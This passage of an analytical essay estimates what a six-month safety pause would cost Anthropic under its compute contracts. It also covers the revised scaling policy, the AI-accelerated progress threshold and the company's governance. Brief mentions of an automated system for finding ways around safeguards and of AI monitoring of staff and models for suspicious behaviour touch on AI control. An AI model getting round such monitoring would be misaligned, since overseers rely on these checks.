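3. Growth depends on stronger models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI do more and more of the work of building its successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails.
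4. A pause for safety therefore costs more with every contract Anthropic signs.

The fourth step is an inference from the other three, and neither Kahn nor Mowshowitz draws it. The newsletter Memorandum comes close, arguing that an AI lab that stops committing to compute "does not pause gracefully" but loses customers and staff, and eventually the ability to do safety research. That is a reason to keep signing contracts, but it does little to show how existing ones limit a company.

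Anthropic's best-known critics accuse it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement does not mention compute contracts. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

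Scherer (2026) discusses the contracts in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, but he worries that workers, small investors and retirees will lose money when the payments come due.

### What a six-month halt would cost

A pause could mean that Anthropic stops releasing new models, stops training them, or stops selling Claude altogether. These would have very different costs.

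If Anthropic only stopped releasing new models, the halt would cost it the revenue it missed. It would owe about $35 billion under its contracts over six months, at the first year's rate, whether or not it halted. The table extends the earlier coverage test, assuming that the halt began in October 2026 and that growth returned to its previous rate after the halt.

| Revenue during the halt | Growth per quarter otherwise | Revenue to end of 2030 | Left after other costs and $451.6 billion |
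|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 8% | $621 billion | 0 |
| Stays level | 8% | $531 billion | −$66 billion |
| Falls 10% a quarter | 8% | $432 billion | −$138 billion |
| No halt | 15% | $1,269 billion | +$471 billion |
| Stays level | 15% | $962 billion | +$248 billion |
| Falls 10% a quarter | 15% | $780 billion | +$116 billion |

Anthropic's savings of about $264 billion would cover even the worst of these results, but the halt would still be very expensive. With 15% growth and level sales during the halt, Anthropic would miss about $8 billion of revenue in those six months, but about $307 billion by the end of 2030, because its revenue would be half a year behind in every later quarter.

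The weakest assumption is that growth would recover. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If rivals are moving at a similar speed, a six-month halt would leave Anthropic as far behind as a one-year halt would have in 2025. Slower revenue could also delay the $20 billion that Google has promised if Anthropic meets revenue targets.

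Withdrawing Claude from sale for six months would be far more drastic. Contract payments and other costs would use up about $45 billion, or a sixth of Anthropic's savings. Anthropic could pay that, but many customers would have moved to another model by the time Claude returned.

### Does growth need new models?

The third quarter of 2026 suggests that it does, since revenue growth slowed while Claude was doing relatively badly against its competitors.

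The second quarter is evidence to the contrary. According to The Next Web, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model on safety grounds and released a version of it four days before filing for its listing, which puts the release in late May, after most of the quarter had passed. Revenue for the quarter still grew by 144%. Anthropic could hold back one model without losing sales because its other models were good enough and customers wanted more of them. This is only weak evidence about what would happen in a halt long enough for rivals to overtake all of its models.

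### What Anthropic could do with the machines

The contracts matter most if Anthropic stops training. A company that paid only for the computing it used could save money by switching off its training machines. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about 73% of its compute for training and other research. At that share, about $26 billion of the next six months' payments would be for machines no longer used for research. Each new take-or-pay contract for training capacity would increase that amount, so the fourth step of the argument holds for this kind of pause.

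Anthropic could use the machines that would otherwise sit idle to serve customers, many of whom wanted more than they could get. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. At the first half's rate of almost $7 of revenue per dollar of serving compute, Anthropic could pay for all the idle machines by selling the use of about 15% of them. But customers would have to buy about 75% more than they did in the third quarter, without a new model to attract them. A smaller increase would cover part of the cost.

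The company could also use the machines for safety research. Amodei describes current models as a rich source of insight into how AI goes wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. That research would be the reason for a pause, but it would not bring in money to cover the rent on the machines.

Anthropic could try to rent its unused capacity to someone else, if its suppliers agreed. During a shortage, the most eager renters would probably be other AI companies, so Anthropic would be helping its rivals train while it paused. If all the leading companies paused together, Anthropic would not lose customers to rivals that kept training, but fewer companies would want to rent the capacity.

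Anthropic can end some of the contracts early. From early 2027 it can end its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, and Patience reports that it may terminate the $34.9 billion Lambda contract because Lambda missed a deadline for its lease. Most of the large contracts have no such terms, and pausing for safety would not give Anthropic grounds to terminate for a supplier's breach.

### What Anthropic's own rules require

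The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how Anthropic handles dangerous capabilities in its models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, calls this the only commitment in the policy that bound the company.

Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, another critical essay, version 3.0 of the policy instead relies on regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding. Anthropic must still delay if it is ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained a catastrophic risk, but only until it no longer has a lead.

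Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It wrote in the policy that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by PC Gamer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Compute contracts are a less likely cause of the change, because Anthropic had at most about $105 billion of purchase commitments and leases at the end of 2025 and signed its largest deals after the change. The change may instead have made those deals easier to sign, because they depend on steady growth and Anthropic was no longer bound by a promise to pause.

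The new goals do lead to real work. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that in October, almost three months early, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. But that goal did not require it to give up any sales.

The policy also includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Anthropic reached during its share sale. One way to meet it is for AI to help Anthropic make two years' progress in one. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, eight days later, Anthropic said it had done so. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

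Outsiders cannot check those forecasts, because Anthropic has kept some of them confidential, but there is some independent evidence. METR calculated from Anthropic's private August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from another METR report that it had done so by early November.

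Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and test more thoroughly whether its models are safe. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them alone. In the filing where it announced the threshold, Anthropic also raised its total commitments to $900.9 billion. The contracts did not prevent a pause in this case, because no rule required one.

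### Anthropic's case for continuing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he writes, "we would stop". He also thinks a leading company is better able to persuade others to adopt safer practices, although he admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

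Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. One documented example is its dispute with the Pentagon, in which it refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. Anthropic has therefore accepted some commercial loss for a principle, but probably much less than it would lose by going six months without a new model.

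Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down how much the company would be willing to give up for safety. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

Anthropic would prefer a slowdown that applies to everyone. The only step in Amodei's September plan that it took alone was giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. In November he proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A common limit would deal with the largest cost in the estimates above, because rivals could not use the time to overtake Anthropic. But Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that US antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to a limit among themselves,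 and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

### Who could order a pause

Shareholders who opposed a pause would have little power to prevent it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic does not have to put their returns first. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The share structure in Anthropic's prospectus also gives the seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to stockholders.

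The founders therefore matter more than the outside investors. Mowshowitz reports that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and he considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the founders and the board wanted to pause, they could probably withstand a fall in the share price. Anthropic would still have to pay Amazon, Google and Broadcom, because a public benefit purpose does not excuse a company from its contracts.
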